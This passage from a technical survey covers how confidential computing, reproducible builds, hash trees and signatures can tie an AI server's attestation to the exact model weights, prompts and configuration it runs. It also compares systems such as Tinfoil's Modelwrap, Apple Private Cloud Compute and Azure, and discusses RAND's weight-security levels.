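The GPU therefore needs its own root of trust. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the chip has an identity key fused into it and runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The GPU and the confidential VM must then exchange data across a connection that the host controls. In one method, each side places encrypted data in a bounce buffer in ordinary memory, and the other side copies and decrypts it. A newer method encrypts the connection itself and lets the GPU access the VM's memory directly, but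 both the CPU and the GPU must support it.

Checking the VM's report and the GPU's report separately is not enough, because a dishonest host could combine a report from a genuine VM with one from a genuine GPU in another building. In NVIDIA's flow, software in the VM collects the CPU's evidence, the GPU's evidence and the VM's measurements, all tied to one fresh nonce. The shared nonce shows that the evidence is recent, but would not by itself show that it all came from the same server, since the host could forward the nonce to the distant GPU.

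The VM's own software closes that gap. The verifier first checks that the VM contains the expected driver and attestation program. It can then rely on that driver to set up an encrypted session with a GPU, check the GPU's identity and send the weights only through that session. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* calls an official driver the root of trust for attesting the GPU, and advises customers to turn on Secure Boot so that the VM loads only signed drivers. Intel likewise considers GPU-only attestation weaker than a combined check, because the CPU's TEE establishes trust in the GPU and manages the data passing between them.

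*TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026) proposes a common token format for the combined verdict on Intel confidential VMs with NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's cloud. The token would contain one overall result, details for each component, and a temporary key for delivering secrets. The proposal is an early draft with no official standing. It assumes that a VM keeps the same GPUs for as long as it exists, so an operator who replaced a faulty GPU would presumably have to start a new VM.

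Outsiders cannot easily check how well the GPU's part works. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that NVIDIA had not published full specifications, so the researchers had to reconstruct the system from scattered documents and their own experiments. Failures can also be hard to interpret. Google Cloud lists a known fault in which GPU attestation reports a mismatched measurement. Restarting from inside the VM does not clear the fault, so the customer has to stop the VM completely and start it again.

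The protection also slows the model down. Schambach and colleagues ran an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on an NVIDIA H200 with and without confidential computing. The throughput overhead was 62.8 percent when the server handled one request at a time and 35.0 percent when it handled 64 at once. Their application-level check added no measurable overhead beyond that. These figures come from one small model on one GPU, and the largest models need many GPUs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the connections between accelerators out of their design.

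### From a hash to source code that people have read

A measurement identifies a program exactly but does not show what it does. A customer who wants to know whether the loader leaks data has to read its source code and then confirm that the measured program came from that code. The second step is necessary because a compromised build machine could add a back door that appears nowhere in the source.

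A reproducible build provides this link, because the same source code and tools always produce the same file, bit for bit. One party publishes the program, and the others build it themselves and compare hashes. If the hashes match, nobody needs to trust the first party's build machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that every stage has to be reproducible, including compiling the program, assembling it with its libraries and packaging the result for the TEE. A timestamp in any of these files would change the final hash.

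The paper gives two alternatives. Specialists can analyse the finished program and compare it with the source, or everyone can use a program that a third party has already built and checked. Both rely more on somebody else's judgement.

Even when a build is reproducible, someone still has to check that the source code is safe, along with the third-party libraries, and a modern inference server has many of those. If everyone uses the same compromised compiler, they will all reproduce the same back door. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend removing every dependency the loader can do without and checking the build tools. They also distinguish code that only the model owner and the service provider can read from open-source code, which customers can audit too.

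Deployed systems often fall short of this. *OpenPcc* criticises Google's Private AI Compute because its code is closed and Google offers no binary for inspection, which leaves outsiders little to compare a measurement with. Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, audited a live AI service and found that its gateway built its code at start-up, using files saved from earlier runs, instead of running a fixed program with a known hash. The attestation was genuine, but it did not identify the exact code handling customers' questions or show whether someone had installed an administrator login key. Bednar still considered the attestation much better evidence than an ordinary privacy promise, which seems right, but a customer would have to read the audit to find out how much it covered.

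NVIDIA's design does not require reproducible builds. According to NVIDIA, the parties can usually agree on signed files and measured builds without showing each other their source code, though high-assurance deployments may still need source review or reproducible builds. The design does not protect against a malicious image, so a customer with secrets to keep from the model provider has good reason to ask for either.

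### What RAND asks for at levels 4 and 5

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND defined five levels of security against the theft of weights. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-backed hacking groups. Level 5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

Level 4 calls for confidential computing once it is available, with three conditions. The TEE has to resist physical attack, which RAND said GPU versions did not do in 2024. The hardware has to generate the weight encryption key inside the TEE and keep it only there. The TEE may run only signed code that auditors have examined, and that code may output only the model's responses.

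The second condition rules out most of the arrangements described above. In the Pattern Labs and Anthropic reference design, an outside service holds the key, but according to the paper, levels 4 and 5 effectively require putting the key service inside the TEE. NVIDIA's architecture also uses a key service outside the VM and does not cover physical attacks, so it fails two of RAND's requirements for level 4.

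In addition to attestation, RAND's Level 4 requires hardware that limits how much data can leave the place where the weights are stored, for example to 5 percent of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1,600 bytes per second, which is fewer than 300 words of English per second across all users of that installation. A thief who had defeated every other protection would still need 20 years to copy the whole model at that rate, though a compressed copy would take less.

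At level 5, the weights must stay either on a completely isolated network or inside specialised hardware that holds the weights themselves, not just the key. That hardware could run the model and fine-tune it within limits, but it would have no function for outputting the weights. RAND knew of no existing device of this kind. Level 5 also forbids any backup method for recovering a lost key, so data encrypted under it would be permanently lost. BitLocker, by contrast, saves a recovery password before it turns protection on.

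These levels concern theft. RAND mentions that comparing software with a trusted copy could also protect a system's integrity, but says this is not the focus of its report. An operator could therefore meet level 5 and still give customers no evidence of which model answered them.

RAND does not appear to have revised levels 4 and 5 since 2024. In 2026 it extended the framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, which are harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads. RAND described its levels as a guide, not a standard. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project with more than 50 participants from AI companies, chip suppliers, data centres and the national security field, is trying to write a standard for level 5. Its first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and other things that organisations would have to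 start planning now to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

### BitLocker and attested key release compared

The two systems differ most in what happens after a failed check. A BitLocker owner with the recovery password can unlock the disk regardless of the measurements. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* lets the operator restart or replace a failed VM in an emergency, but this access does not include the keys or let the operator bypass approval of new measurements. A model's owner can tolerate a lockout more easily than a laptop's owner, because the model's owner normally has another copy of the weights, while the laptop may hold the only copy of its files.

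The table describes BitLocker with a TPM, and attested key release with a separate key service, as in NVIDIA's architecture.

| | BitLocker | Attested key release |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The laptop's own TPM, under a policy fixed when BitLocker sealed the key | A verifier and a key-release service, under a policy that their administrators can change |
| Where the key is held | On the disk, encrypted so that only that TPM can unseal it; in the laptop's memory after release | In the key-release service, or stored in a form that only the service can unwrap; in the TEE's memory after release |
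| What is measured | The firmware and boot manager, or the Secure Boot policy and the boot manager's signer | The VM's firmware, boot software, drivers and inference server, and the state of the CPU and GPU; the weights only if the design adds them |
| What happens on a mismatch | The TPM withholds the key and the owner sees a recovery prompt | The service refuses the key, the model stays encrypted and the operator gets an error with a reason |
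| How recovery works | The owner enters a recovery password, and BitLocker adopts the current measurements | Staff restore the approved software, or review and register the new measurements before the service releases the key |

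## Tying learned parameters to a measurement

When a server attests itself before it receives a model key, its report usually covers the program that loads the weights but not the weights themselves. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) defines a TEE's measurement as a hash of its initial code and configuration.

The server reads its weights after the hardware has taken its measurement, often from a disk that the host controls. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves AI models from confidential VMs, describes the problem as one of timing.

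In the toy example, the register holds 35 after an expected start-up. The programs in that start-up represent all the software on an AI server, including the model loader. The register holds 35 whether the loader then reads the model that an auditor examined, a cheaper model, or one that someone has retrained to sabotage code.

Suppose instead that the loader hashes the weights first and extends the register with the result. If the audited weights have a digest of 60, the register moves to 7 × 35 + 60 = 305, which leaves a remainder of 2. Weights with a digest of 61 would leave 3, so a verifier that expects 2 would reject them. The harder part is making sure that the loader uses the same bytes it hashed, and that a customer can find out which model has the digest 60.

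The gap exists because Pattern Labs and Anthropic sensibly want a loader that contains nothing specific to one model. One reason is that anyone who obtains the program could extract any of the model owner's secrets it contained. The key still goes to an approved program, which is enough for an owner who only wants to keep the weights secret, but not for a customer who wants to know which model is answering.

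BitLocker's designers also had to deal with data that changes what trusted code does. They chose which boot settings to check. Nobody can tell which of 400 billion parameters matter for security, so a check on the weights has to cover all of them.

### Why encryption is not enough

BitLocker measures only the start-up programs and relies on encryption to protect the rest of Windows. Ferguson explained that BitLocker switches from measurement to encryption as early as possible because every patch to a measured program forces it to reseal its keys.

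An AI company with secret weights could rely on encryption in the same way. If it releases the key only to an approved loader, any file that decrypts into a working model should be the company's own. That argument depends on the cipher and on who holds the key.

BitLocker's cipher stores no authentication codes, so it decrypts altered data without reporting an error. In the XTS mode that Windows now uses, changing one encrypted byte randomizes a 16-byte block of the decrypted data, which holds eight parameters at two bytes each. With the cipher in Ferguson's paper, the same change randomizes a whole sector of at least 512 bytes, or 256 parameters. A model with billions of parameters might show no obvious sign of damage in either case.

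Counter mode, another common way to encrypt large files, gives even less protection against tampering. Flipping one encrypted bit flips the same bit after decryption, so someone who knew where a parameter was in the file could reverse its sign without being able to read it.

Authenticated encryption fixes this by storing an authentication tag with each piece of the file. The loader rejects any piece whose tag is wrong. For BitLocker, storing a tag beside each 512-byte sector would have halved the disk's capacity. Reserving one sector in every 16 for tags would have used only about 6 percent of the disk, but it would have caused the slower writes and power-failure risk that Ferguson's team wanted to avoid.

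Darren Moffat, an engineer at Sun Microsystems, pointed out in a 2009 mailing-list discussion of Ferguson's paper that these limits come from encrypting below the filesystem. Sun had built encryption into its ZFS filesystem, where sector sizes were not a constraint, and ZFS used authentication codes. A company that encrypts a weights file is not constrained by sector sizes either, so it can add authentication codes too. One 16-byte code per megabyte adds about 13 megabytes to an 800-gigabyte model.

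With tags, a host operator who lacks the key cannot alter the weights undetected. The tags also have to cover each piece's position and the file's length, or an attacker could rearrange or remove genuine pieces undetected.

An older file encrypted under the same key would still pass. Tinfoil acknowledges this limit in the optional encrypted volumes it offers for customers' data. The volumes detect altered contents, but not the replay of old sectors or the restoration of an old copy of the disk. The owner of the weights can avoid this problem by encrypting each version under a new key. The key-release service then controls which version a server can load.

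Authenticated encryption with a separate key per version therefore comes close to solving the problem for a model owner who distrusts the host, but it does little for a customer who distrusts the model owner. Only someone with the key can check the tags, and anyone with the key can produce valid tags for a different model. The customer needs a value they can check without the key, such as a hash or a public-key signature.

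NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes an architecture in which a confidential VM fetches models that are both encrypted and signed directly into its protected memory.

### Four ways to bind the weights

The main methods differ in when the server checks the weights and in what has to change when the provider releases a new model.

| Method | What the measurement covers | When the server checks the weights | What a new model requires |
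|---|---|---|---|
| Build the weights into the measured image | The software and weights together | At launch, or as it reads the image | A new image and a new reference value |
| Hash the weights into a register | The software and the weights, as separate entries | Once, before it answers any requests | A new reference value for the weights |
| Have a measured loader check a signature | The loader and the public key that it accepts | Once, before it answers any requests | A new signature |
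| Put a root hash in the measured configuration | The software and a short hash that commits to the weights | On every read from the disk | A new configuration and a new reference value |

Building the weights into the image leaves the fewest separate parts to track, but a small security patch then requires rebuilding and distributing an image of several hundred gigabytes. Tinfoil decided against this because most of its image is the same for every model. The hardware of a confidential VM also commonly measures only a small first part of the image, such as the firmware and kernel, so the rest needs a root hash anyway.

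Hashing the weights into a register is the closest equivalent to measured boot. Intel TDX gives each confidential VM four registers that its software can extend while it runs. Some research prototypes put the hash in a signed statement instead. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a system in which the TEE hashes the weights once at start-up, signs the result and reuses it for every answer. *KNOX* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, also hashes the weights of each model in the agent's pipeline once per run, so that nobody can replace the model that plans the work or the one that judges it.

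In either case, the loader has to hash the same copy of the weights it uses. If it reads them from the disk once to hash them and again to load the model, a host that controls the disk could supply the approved weights the first time and different ones the second. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

Duddu and He avoid the flaw by hashing the copy in the TEE's protected memory. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to training data. If the whole dataset fits in protected memory, *PAL*M* measures it once as it loads. If the dataset stays on an outside disk, *PAL*M* measures each record when using it, because the host could change the disk at any time.

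Large models may not fit in protected memory. Duddu and He's test VM had 128 gigabytes, ample for models of seven to nine billion parameters but too little for a 554-gigabyte model. A loader could instead hash each piece on its way to the accelerator and answer no requests until the final hash matched. It would detect a bad file only at the end, after the accelerator had received most of it.

A signature check is more flexible. In the OpenSSF Model Signing format, the publisher signs a manifest that lists the model's files with a hash of each one. The signature goes into a separate file, so signing does not alter the model. The publisher can sign with an ordinary private key or use a service such as Sigstore, which issues a short-lived certificate for a verified identity and records the signature in a public log.

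A measured loader that contains the publisher's public key can check the signature, hash the files and compare the hashes with the manifest. The publisher can then release new models without anyone changing the loader's reference value. The drawback, as with relying on PCR 7, is that the measurement identifies who may sign but not which model the server loaded. A loader could make up for that by also reporting the manifest's hash.

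Tinfoil objects that a signature proves authenticity only when it is checked, and that a malicious hypervisor could change the disk afterward. This is a fair criticism of checking a downloaded file and then rereading it from the host's disk, but not really of signatures, because a loader could verify the copy in protected memory. Linux can also check a signature on a root hash, which combines a publisher's approval with a check on every read.

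### Checking one block at a time

A server using an ordinary hash has to read the whole file before it can verify any of it, but a hash tree lets it check each part separately.

To build one, a program divides the file into blocks and hashes each block. It then hashes groups of those hashes, groups of the results, and so on until one root hash remains. Suppose a toy weights file has four blocks with digests of 5, 8, 13 and 72, and that each pair combines as (7 × left + right) mod 101:

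- The left pair gives 7 × 5 + 8 = 43.
- The right pair gives 7 × 13 + 72 = 163, which leaves 62.
- The root hash is 7 × 43 + 62 = 363, which leaves 60.

To check the fourth block, the server hashes it and reads two stored values, the 13 next to it and the 43 from the other half of the tree. It doesn't need to read the other three blocks. If someone has altered the fourth block so that its digest is 73, the right-hand pair gives 63 and the computed root is 61, so the check fails.

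The stored hashes can sit on the same untrusted disk as the weights. With a cryptographic hash function, an attacker cannot feasibly find false values that produce the expected root. Only the root hash needs protection, and it is 32 bytes long however large the file is.

The Linux kernel feature dm-verity uses such a tree to check a read-only disk. When a program reads a block, the kernel follows the block's hashes up to the root and compares the result with the expected root hash. The program gets the data if they match and a read error if they don't. Programs need no changes to work with dm-verity. According to Tinfoil, Android phones have used this method to check their system software since 2013.

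This approach works for data that doesn't change, since every write would alter the root hash. It suits model weights, which a server only needs to read, but would not suit the disk of a working laptop.

### Modelwrap

Tinfoil's open-source tool, Modelwrap, uses dm-verity to tie a model's weights to the measurement of a confidential VM. The process is as follows:

1. Modelwrap downloads a model from Hugging Face, a website that hosts published models. The request specifies an exact version, and the tool compares the files with Hugging Face's checksums.
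2. It arranges the files in a fixed way and writes them to a read-only disk image, so that anyone who repeats the process gets the same image.
3. It builds a hash tree over 4-kilobyte blocks of the image and outputs the root hash.
4. Tinfoil puts the root hash in a configuration file, together with the versions of the VM and the server software. It publishes this file.
5. The hash of the configuration file goes into the kernel command line, the short list of settings that the kernel receives when it starts. The CPU's launch measurement covers this line.
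6. When the VM starts, it compares the configuration file with the hash on the command line. It then attaches the weights disk, using the root hash from the file.
7. The inference server reads the weights normally while dm-verity checks each block.

The CPU measures the kernel and a short value that commits to the weights, but still not the weights themselves. The kernel enforces that commitment, so a verifier that trusts it to do so can know which weights the server will be able to read from that disk before the server has read any.

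A 4-kilobyte block holds 128 hashes of 32 bytes each, so each level of the tree is about 1/128 the size of the level below. The whole tree is about 1/127 the size of the data, which agrees with the 0.8 percent that Tinfoil measured. For Kimi K2, a 554-gigabyte model, this is about 4.4 gigabytes of hashes for 135 million blocks of data.

Tinfoil timed the packaging of three models:

| Model | Size | Packaging time |
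|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 549 MB | 5 seconds |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 183 GB | 4 minutes 5 seconds |
| Kimi K2 | 554 GB | 13 minutes 25 seconds |

Packaging happens once per model version, but verification adds time at each load. Reading the files from a fast solid-state disk took about 80 percent longer with verification when none of the data was cached in memory. Tinfoil expects some improvement from Linux 6.19, whose changes to dm-verity make such reads roughly 35 percent faster.

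Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, dm-verity does no more checking and the model runs at full speed. An operator that restarts its servers once a week would hardly notice the delay, but it might matter to one that starts extra servers whenever demand rises, because customers would wait longer for the added capacity.

For a published model, anyone can run Modelwrap on the same version and compare the root hash with Tinfoil's. This is the strongest check available to a customer, because it connects the attestation report to files the customer can download and test. With private weights, the customer can only confirm that the root hash has not changed.

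Chantasantitam and colleagues describe a system in which a TEE carries out an operation such as fine-tuning, quantisation or a benchmark test, and signs hashes of the inputs and outputs. A provider could use this to prove that a new hash belongs to a quantised copy of an already audited model, without showing anyone the weights. The system added less than 11 percent overhead to common operations. However, the provider would have to run those operations inside the TEE, so it could not produce this evidence later for a model it had made elsewhere.

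In Tinfoil's ordinary service, requests first go to a router, a separate confidential VM that passes them to the right model. The customer's software verifies the router, and the router verifies the model's VM. The router's code contains a fixed list that assigns each model to a public code repository, but the router accepts the latest release from that repository. Tinfoil could therefore publish a release with different weights under the same model name without changing the router's measurement.

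The change would be visible, because each release goes into a public log and the router lists the releases it currently accepts. But a customer who needs one exact set of weights has to check that list as well as the router's attestation.

### What deployed systems measure

Providers differ in what they measure and in how much of it outsiders can check. BlindLlama's *Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs)* describes a server for open models that records their weights in PCRs. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* introduced the service that handles iPhone requests too demanding for the phone. Russinovich's *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing* (2024) describes Microsoft's design, and Google has described its service, Private AI Compute.

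| System | What the provider measures, logs or has reviewed | Does this identify the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Tinfoil | The firmware, kernel and configuration, including a root hash of the weights | Yes, and outsiders can recompute the root hash for published models |
| BlindLlama | The boot software, server code, weights and the certificate for secure connections | Yes, by a hash in a PCR |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | The code in each software release; code and models share the same integrity protection on the server | Apple's commitment to publish measurements refers to code, not to weights |
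| Azure confidential inferencing | The hashes of containers, and the policies that govern them | Only if a listed container or policy includes them |
| Google Private AI Compute, first release | The system's design, which an outside auditor reviewed | Not by itself, since the review concerned the design |

BlindLlama's server hashes the model weights into a PCR, and the customer's software compares the signed PCR values with the expected ones. However, the TPM is a virtual one that the cloud provider's hypervisor supplies in software. BlindLlama's documentation warns that Azure did not provide a signed endorsement for the TPM's attestation key, so a customer could not fully verify that the key signing the PCR values belonged to a genuine Azure TPM.

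It is less clear whether Apple's measurements cover the weights. According to Apple's 2024 announcement, all code and model assets on a server have the same integrity protection that Apple uses for its computers' system files, which should prevent an intruder from altering the weights on the disk. An Apple device also sends its request only to a server whose measurements match a release in a public log. But Apple committed to publishing "the measurements of all code", and weights are not code in the usual sense. Based on the announcement, the servers probably run weights that Apple approved, but it is less certain that an outsider could tell which ones.

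Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, found a way to send their own prompts to Apple's servers. They concluded from the model's answers that it had stayed the same from December 2025 to early March 2026, although a new one was announced in January. A published hash of the weights would have let them settle the question by comparing two values.

In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres and NVIDIA's GPUs. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises that outsiders will be able to inspect every component "from firmware through the host and guest OS stacks to application code", and that it will publish all binaries, the finished program files. These commitments again concern software. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded a 2026 contents list for Apple's security guide that includes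 "cloud-distributed assets" for managing a server's behaviour between restarts. A launch measurement doesn't cover such files unless a measured program checks them.

In Azure's design, an agent inside the VM checks each container (a program packaged with the libraries it needs) before it runs. An append-only ledger records the container hashes and policies and, according to *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing*, can also point to source code and build logs. A container's hash covers the model weights if they are in its image, but weights fetched after the container starts need a separate check.

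The Azure service is also limited. Microsoft lists it for Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, and *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign* (Russinovich, 2026) still listed it as a preview.

For Google's first release, customers had to rely largely on the auditor's judgement. Google described the audit as a foundation and said it planned to add attestation that would let outsiders verify more for themselves.

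### The other files that affect the answers

A matching hash of the weights does not guarantee the same answers. For example, the tokenizer turns the model's numerical output into text. If someone swapped its entries for "yes" and "no", a model that selected "yes" would print "no", even though its weights were unchanged.

Changes to the chat template or the configuration can be harder to notice. An altered configuration file could, for example, change the token that ends an answer, making the model stop too early. The simplest protection is to put these files in the same disk image as the weights, as Modelwrap does, so that changing any of them changes the root hash.

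A measurement has to cover the inference server's launch options as well as its program and data files. Tinfoil mentions that a provider might quietly reduce quality by quantising the weights or by shortening the context window, the amount of text the model can consider at once. The provider can shorten the context window with a server setting, which leaves the weights file untouched. Some servers, including the widely used vLLM, can also quantise the weights as they load them. The file on the disk would then match its published hash while the model ran with less precise parameters.

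Published source code does not show how a provider has configured it. Dittmar and colleagues overwrote the signatures on access tokens with zeros, and Apple's servers still accepted the tokens. Apple's published code includes a signature check, but the check did not appear to be active.

Adapters raise a different problem because one server may hold many and apply a different one to each request. A start-up measurement of the base model doesn't show which adapter the server used for a particular answer. If the server uses only one adapter, it can hash the base model and adapter together, as Duddu and He do.

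The base model and the adapter may also belong to different companies. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) proposes a design for a private adapter whose owner and customer don't trust each other. Both verify the same confidential VM directly before the owner releases the adapter's decryption key and the customer releases the question. The design ties their approvals to the base model and adapter in the VM's memory, not just to file names on disk.

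System prompts, the instructions that a provider places before a conversation, are the hardest to include in a launch measurement. A provider may revise a prompt several times a week, use different versions for different customers, and want to keep the text secret. If the measurement covered the prompt, each revision would require a new reference value and a restart.

The alternative is to bind the prompt to each answer. In Duddu and He's design, the TEE signs a hash of the system prompt, the customer's input, the measurement of the weights and the output. *KNOX* similarly records the weights' hash with the prompt, context and output of each call. A customer can then check that an answer came from a given model under a given prompt.

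Requesting a hardware report for every answer would be slow. Duddu and He's TEE therefore creates a signing key in its protected memory, obtains one hardware report for that key, and signs later statements with the key. It can also arrange a batch of results in a hash tree and sign only the root. Each customer receives the few hashes needed to check their own result, without seeing other customers' results.

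If the system prompt is secret, its owner can publish a hash of it instead of the text. Customers can then detect a change but cannot tell what changed. The hash should include a random value, because otherwise someone could guess the wording of a short prompt and check each guess against the hash.

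## What attestation misses: changes after loading and weaknesses in the hardware

A measurement describes a file only at the moment a program hashed it, but a server may use its copy of the weights for weeks afterwards. If something alters that copy, the measurement stays the same. A careful loader narrows this gap between check and use by using the same bytes that it hashed, but those bytes can still change once the model starts answering questions.

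In the toy example, the register holds 2 after the loader has hashed the audited weights, which have a digest of 60. If an intruder changed some parameters in memory a week later, the weights would have a digest of 61, but the register would still hold 2. The server could then sign a new report of 2 for every customer who asked. If the server had loaded the altered weights from the start, the register would hold 3.

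### After BitLocker releases the key

BitLocker has the same gap. Once Windows has started, the disk stays unlocked until the computer shuts down or hibernates, and Windows decrypts files for any program with permission to read them. An attacker who exploits a bug in genuine Windows doesn't need the disk key to read files. The TPM correctly released the key at startup, but it doesn't control which programs can read files afterward.

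TechSpot's *A new Windows zero-day reportedly gets past BitLocker* (2026) described a flaw in the Windows 11 lock screen that let someone at the keyboard reach files on a disk that BitLocker had already unlocked. Microsoft had not fixed it when the article appeared on 21 November, and TechSpot expected no fix before the next monthly update, due on 8 December. *Windows 11's June update shuts down an intentional BitLocker backdoor* (Okemwa, 2026) reported that Microsoft had fixed a different BitLocker flaw in its June update. The fix does not show that anyone put the flaw there on purpose.

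The lock-screen flaw matters most on computers that unlock with the TPM alone. A startup PIN would probably keep a thief from reaching the lock screen, though TechSpot notes that nobody had tested this. Measured boot could not have detected the flaw, because every program involved was Microsoft's own and every PCR held its expected value.

An AI server is more exposed than a laptop in one respect, because it processes text and files from thousands of strangers a day, while a thief has to sit at the laptop's keyboard. NVIDIA excludes vulnerable inference code from the threats its confidential VMs protect against. An intruder who exploits such code can run instructions inside the protected region, where the hardware treats them the same as the server's own.

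### From the disk to the GPU

The weights pass through several places on their way to the processor that uses them, and each has its own protection.

| Where the weights are | What protects them | Where the protection ends |
|---|---|---|
| On disk | A hash tree, authentication tags or a signature | When the loader has read the data |
| In the confidential VM's memory | Isolation from the host, and sometimes a hash of the copy in memory | At programs inside the VM, which may be able to change the copy |
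| On the way to the GPU | Encryption between the VM's driver and the GPU | When the GPU has decrypted the data |
| In GPU memory | The GPU's confidential mode, which keeps the host out | At the VM's own software, which can tell the GPU to overwrite the weights |

Only the hash, tag or signature checks compare the weights with an expected value, and they normally finish before the weights reach the GPU. After that, the server relies on isolation, which stops the host from changing the weights but would not reveal a change made inside the VM.

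Such a change doesn't require a bug. Some inference servers can replace a model's weights while running, which is useful in training systems that update a model repeatedly. Unless the measured configuration turns this feature off, an operator could swap the model without restarting the server, and the launch measurement would stay the same.

Some servers use NVIDIA's GPUDirect to copy the weights from storage straight into GPU memory, bypassing the CPU's memory to save time. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) point out in *Sentry* that checking the weights on the CPU is incompatible with this shortcut, because the CPU would have to load the model to hash it.

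Restarting the server limits how long a change in memory can last, because the loader reads the weights from disk again and repeats the checks. With a daily restart, the limit is one day, but an intruder who still has access can make the same change again after each restart.

### Hashing the weights on the GPU

Spoczynski and Melara (2025) of Intel Labs, in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, proposed moving the check to the GPU where the model runs. The GPU would divide the weights into pieces, hash many pieces at once and combine the results in a hash tree. If a fine-tune changed only a few layers, the GPU could rehash those layers and reuse the earlier results for the rest.

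They expect this to be safer because the weights no longer travel to another processor between the check and the first use. They also expect it to be faster because a GPU has thousands of small processing units and can read its memory at a terabyte per second or more, about ten times the rate they give for a CPU.

The paper reports no measurements to support its claim that checking a 100-gigabyte model would take seconds instead of minutes, and the section for performance results is empty. Its CPU figures are also inconsistent. It says that hashing 100 gigabytes takes several minutes, but also that hashing 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each takes 50 to 100 hours, or 18 to 36 seconds per model. At that rate, 100 gigabytes would take 36 to 72 seconds, so the advantage of a GPU may be smaller than the paper suggests. The weights also have to reach the GPU first, which takes at least three seconds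 for 100 gigabytes at the 32 gigabytes per second that the researchers give for the connection.

The security claim depends on hardware that was not yet available in October 2025. Spoczynski and Melara list faster hashing as available immediately, but say hardware attestation and tamper-proof checking will be available only with TDX Connect, which extends Intel's confidential VMs to GPUs and other devices. The paper's example code also leaves the model file open to tampering, because it reads the file once to hash it and again to load it, and the file could change in between.

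Gan and Ghodsi, at Purdue University, built a library that hashes a model once it is in GPU memory and checks the result against the publisher's signature. They tested it on image classifiers and on language models up to GPT2-XL, which has about 1.6 billion parameters and takes up to 26 seconds to hash on a 64-core CPU. Their best-performing method was between 11 and 269 times as fast as hashing on the CPU.

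The largest figure is for SHA-3, a hash function that the CPU computes with general-purpose instructions. Modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256, the more common choice, for which the GPU's advantage ranged from 1.1 to 30 times across the methods and models tested. That is still a useful gain, but GPT2-XL takes up about 6 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter and fits on one GPU, whereas the largest models have to be divided among many.

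The library can also hash each layer separately. Unlike a single hash of the whole file, these hashes would let an auditor comparing a fine-tuned model with its parent see which layers had changed.

A hash of GPU memory cannot be compared directly with a published hash of the file, because the server may arrange the parameters differently in memory, split them between GPUs or store them in fewer bits. The publisher would have to calculate an expected value for each arrangement, but the check could then catch a server that quantises the weights as it loads them.

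Neither proposal eliminates the gap, because a hash in GPU memory also reflects only a single moment. Spoczynski and Melara suggest repeating the check while the model runs, and one of their examples does so every 30 seconds. At the highest memory speed they cite, 3 terabytes per second, reading 100 gigabytes takes about 33 milliseconds, or roughly 0.1 percent of each interval. Repeated checks might be practical if hashing could keep up with the reading, but nobody has yet shown that it can for models of that size.

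The program that does the repeated hashing would also have to be separate from the inference server and protected from anyone who controls that server. Otherwise, an intruder could make the server report the expected hash without reading the weights, much as an altered boot manager can falsify later measurements. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the user's machine is secure and consider only tampering before the weights reach the GPU.

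### Proving which model produced an answer

Even a perfect check on GPU memory would not show which model answered a particular question. One server may hold several models, with a router that sends easy questions to a small one and hard questions to a large one. The server's measurements are the same whichever model the router picks. A program inside the TEE can sign a statement that names the model, as in Duddu and He's design, but an intruder who takes over that program can make it name the wrong model.

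Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) try to close this gap with EVOLVE, a system described in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*. They consider takeovers a realistic threat because researchers keep finding flaws in widely used machine-learning libraries, including PyTorch and TensorFlow. EVOLVE is meant to prove that the requested operation ran and that no other code in the VM wrote the output. Before this, engineers had built such proofs of execution mainly for small embedded devices, often with special hardware that servers lack.

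EVOLVE works roughly as follows:

1. Before deployment, a compiler tool rewrites the AI program so that most of its writes to memory pass through a small monitor. So do its indirect calls, whose destinations the program determines only while running.
2. The monitor is part of the confidential VM's firmware, so the launch measurement covers it. Each model has its own section of memory, and the input, the output and the monitor's record have sections of their own.
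3. A customer names a model and sends an input. The monitor marks that model as the only one allowed to write the output.
4. While the model runs, the monitor checks each write and indirect call. It blocks forbidden writes and records every violation.
5. When the model finishes, the monitor puts the input, the output and its record into a report that the hardware signs.

The record has four flags, which show that the operation started, finished, made no forbidden writes and made no forbidden calls. Suppose a customer asks for the large model, but the small model's code tries to write the answer. The monitor blocks the write and changes the third flag from 1 to 0. The customer then rejects the answer, because the evidence is valid only if all four flags are 1.

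Chantasantitam and colleagues tested EVOLVE on an Intel TDX server with decision trees, which classify data through a series of simple questions, and with small neural networks. With EVOLVE, requests took on average 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for neural networks. In the worst case, a small network took 3.73 times as long. Most of the extra time comes from the monitored writes, which each add about half a microsecond.

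The largest neural network in the tests took up 8.35 megabytes, about 1/1,900 of the 16 gigabytes that a small language model needs. The monitor slowed it less than most of the others because it did more arithmetic between writes, which is encouraging for larger models. But a language model also writes far more intermediate values. If it wrote a million of them for each fragment of text, one at a time, the monitor would add half a second per fragment.

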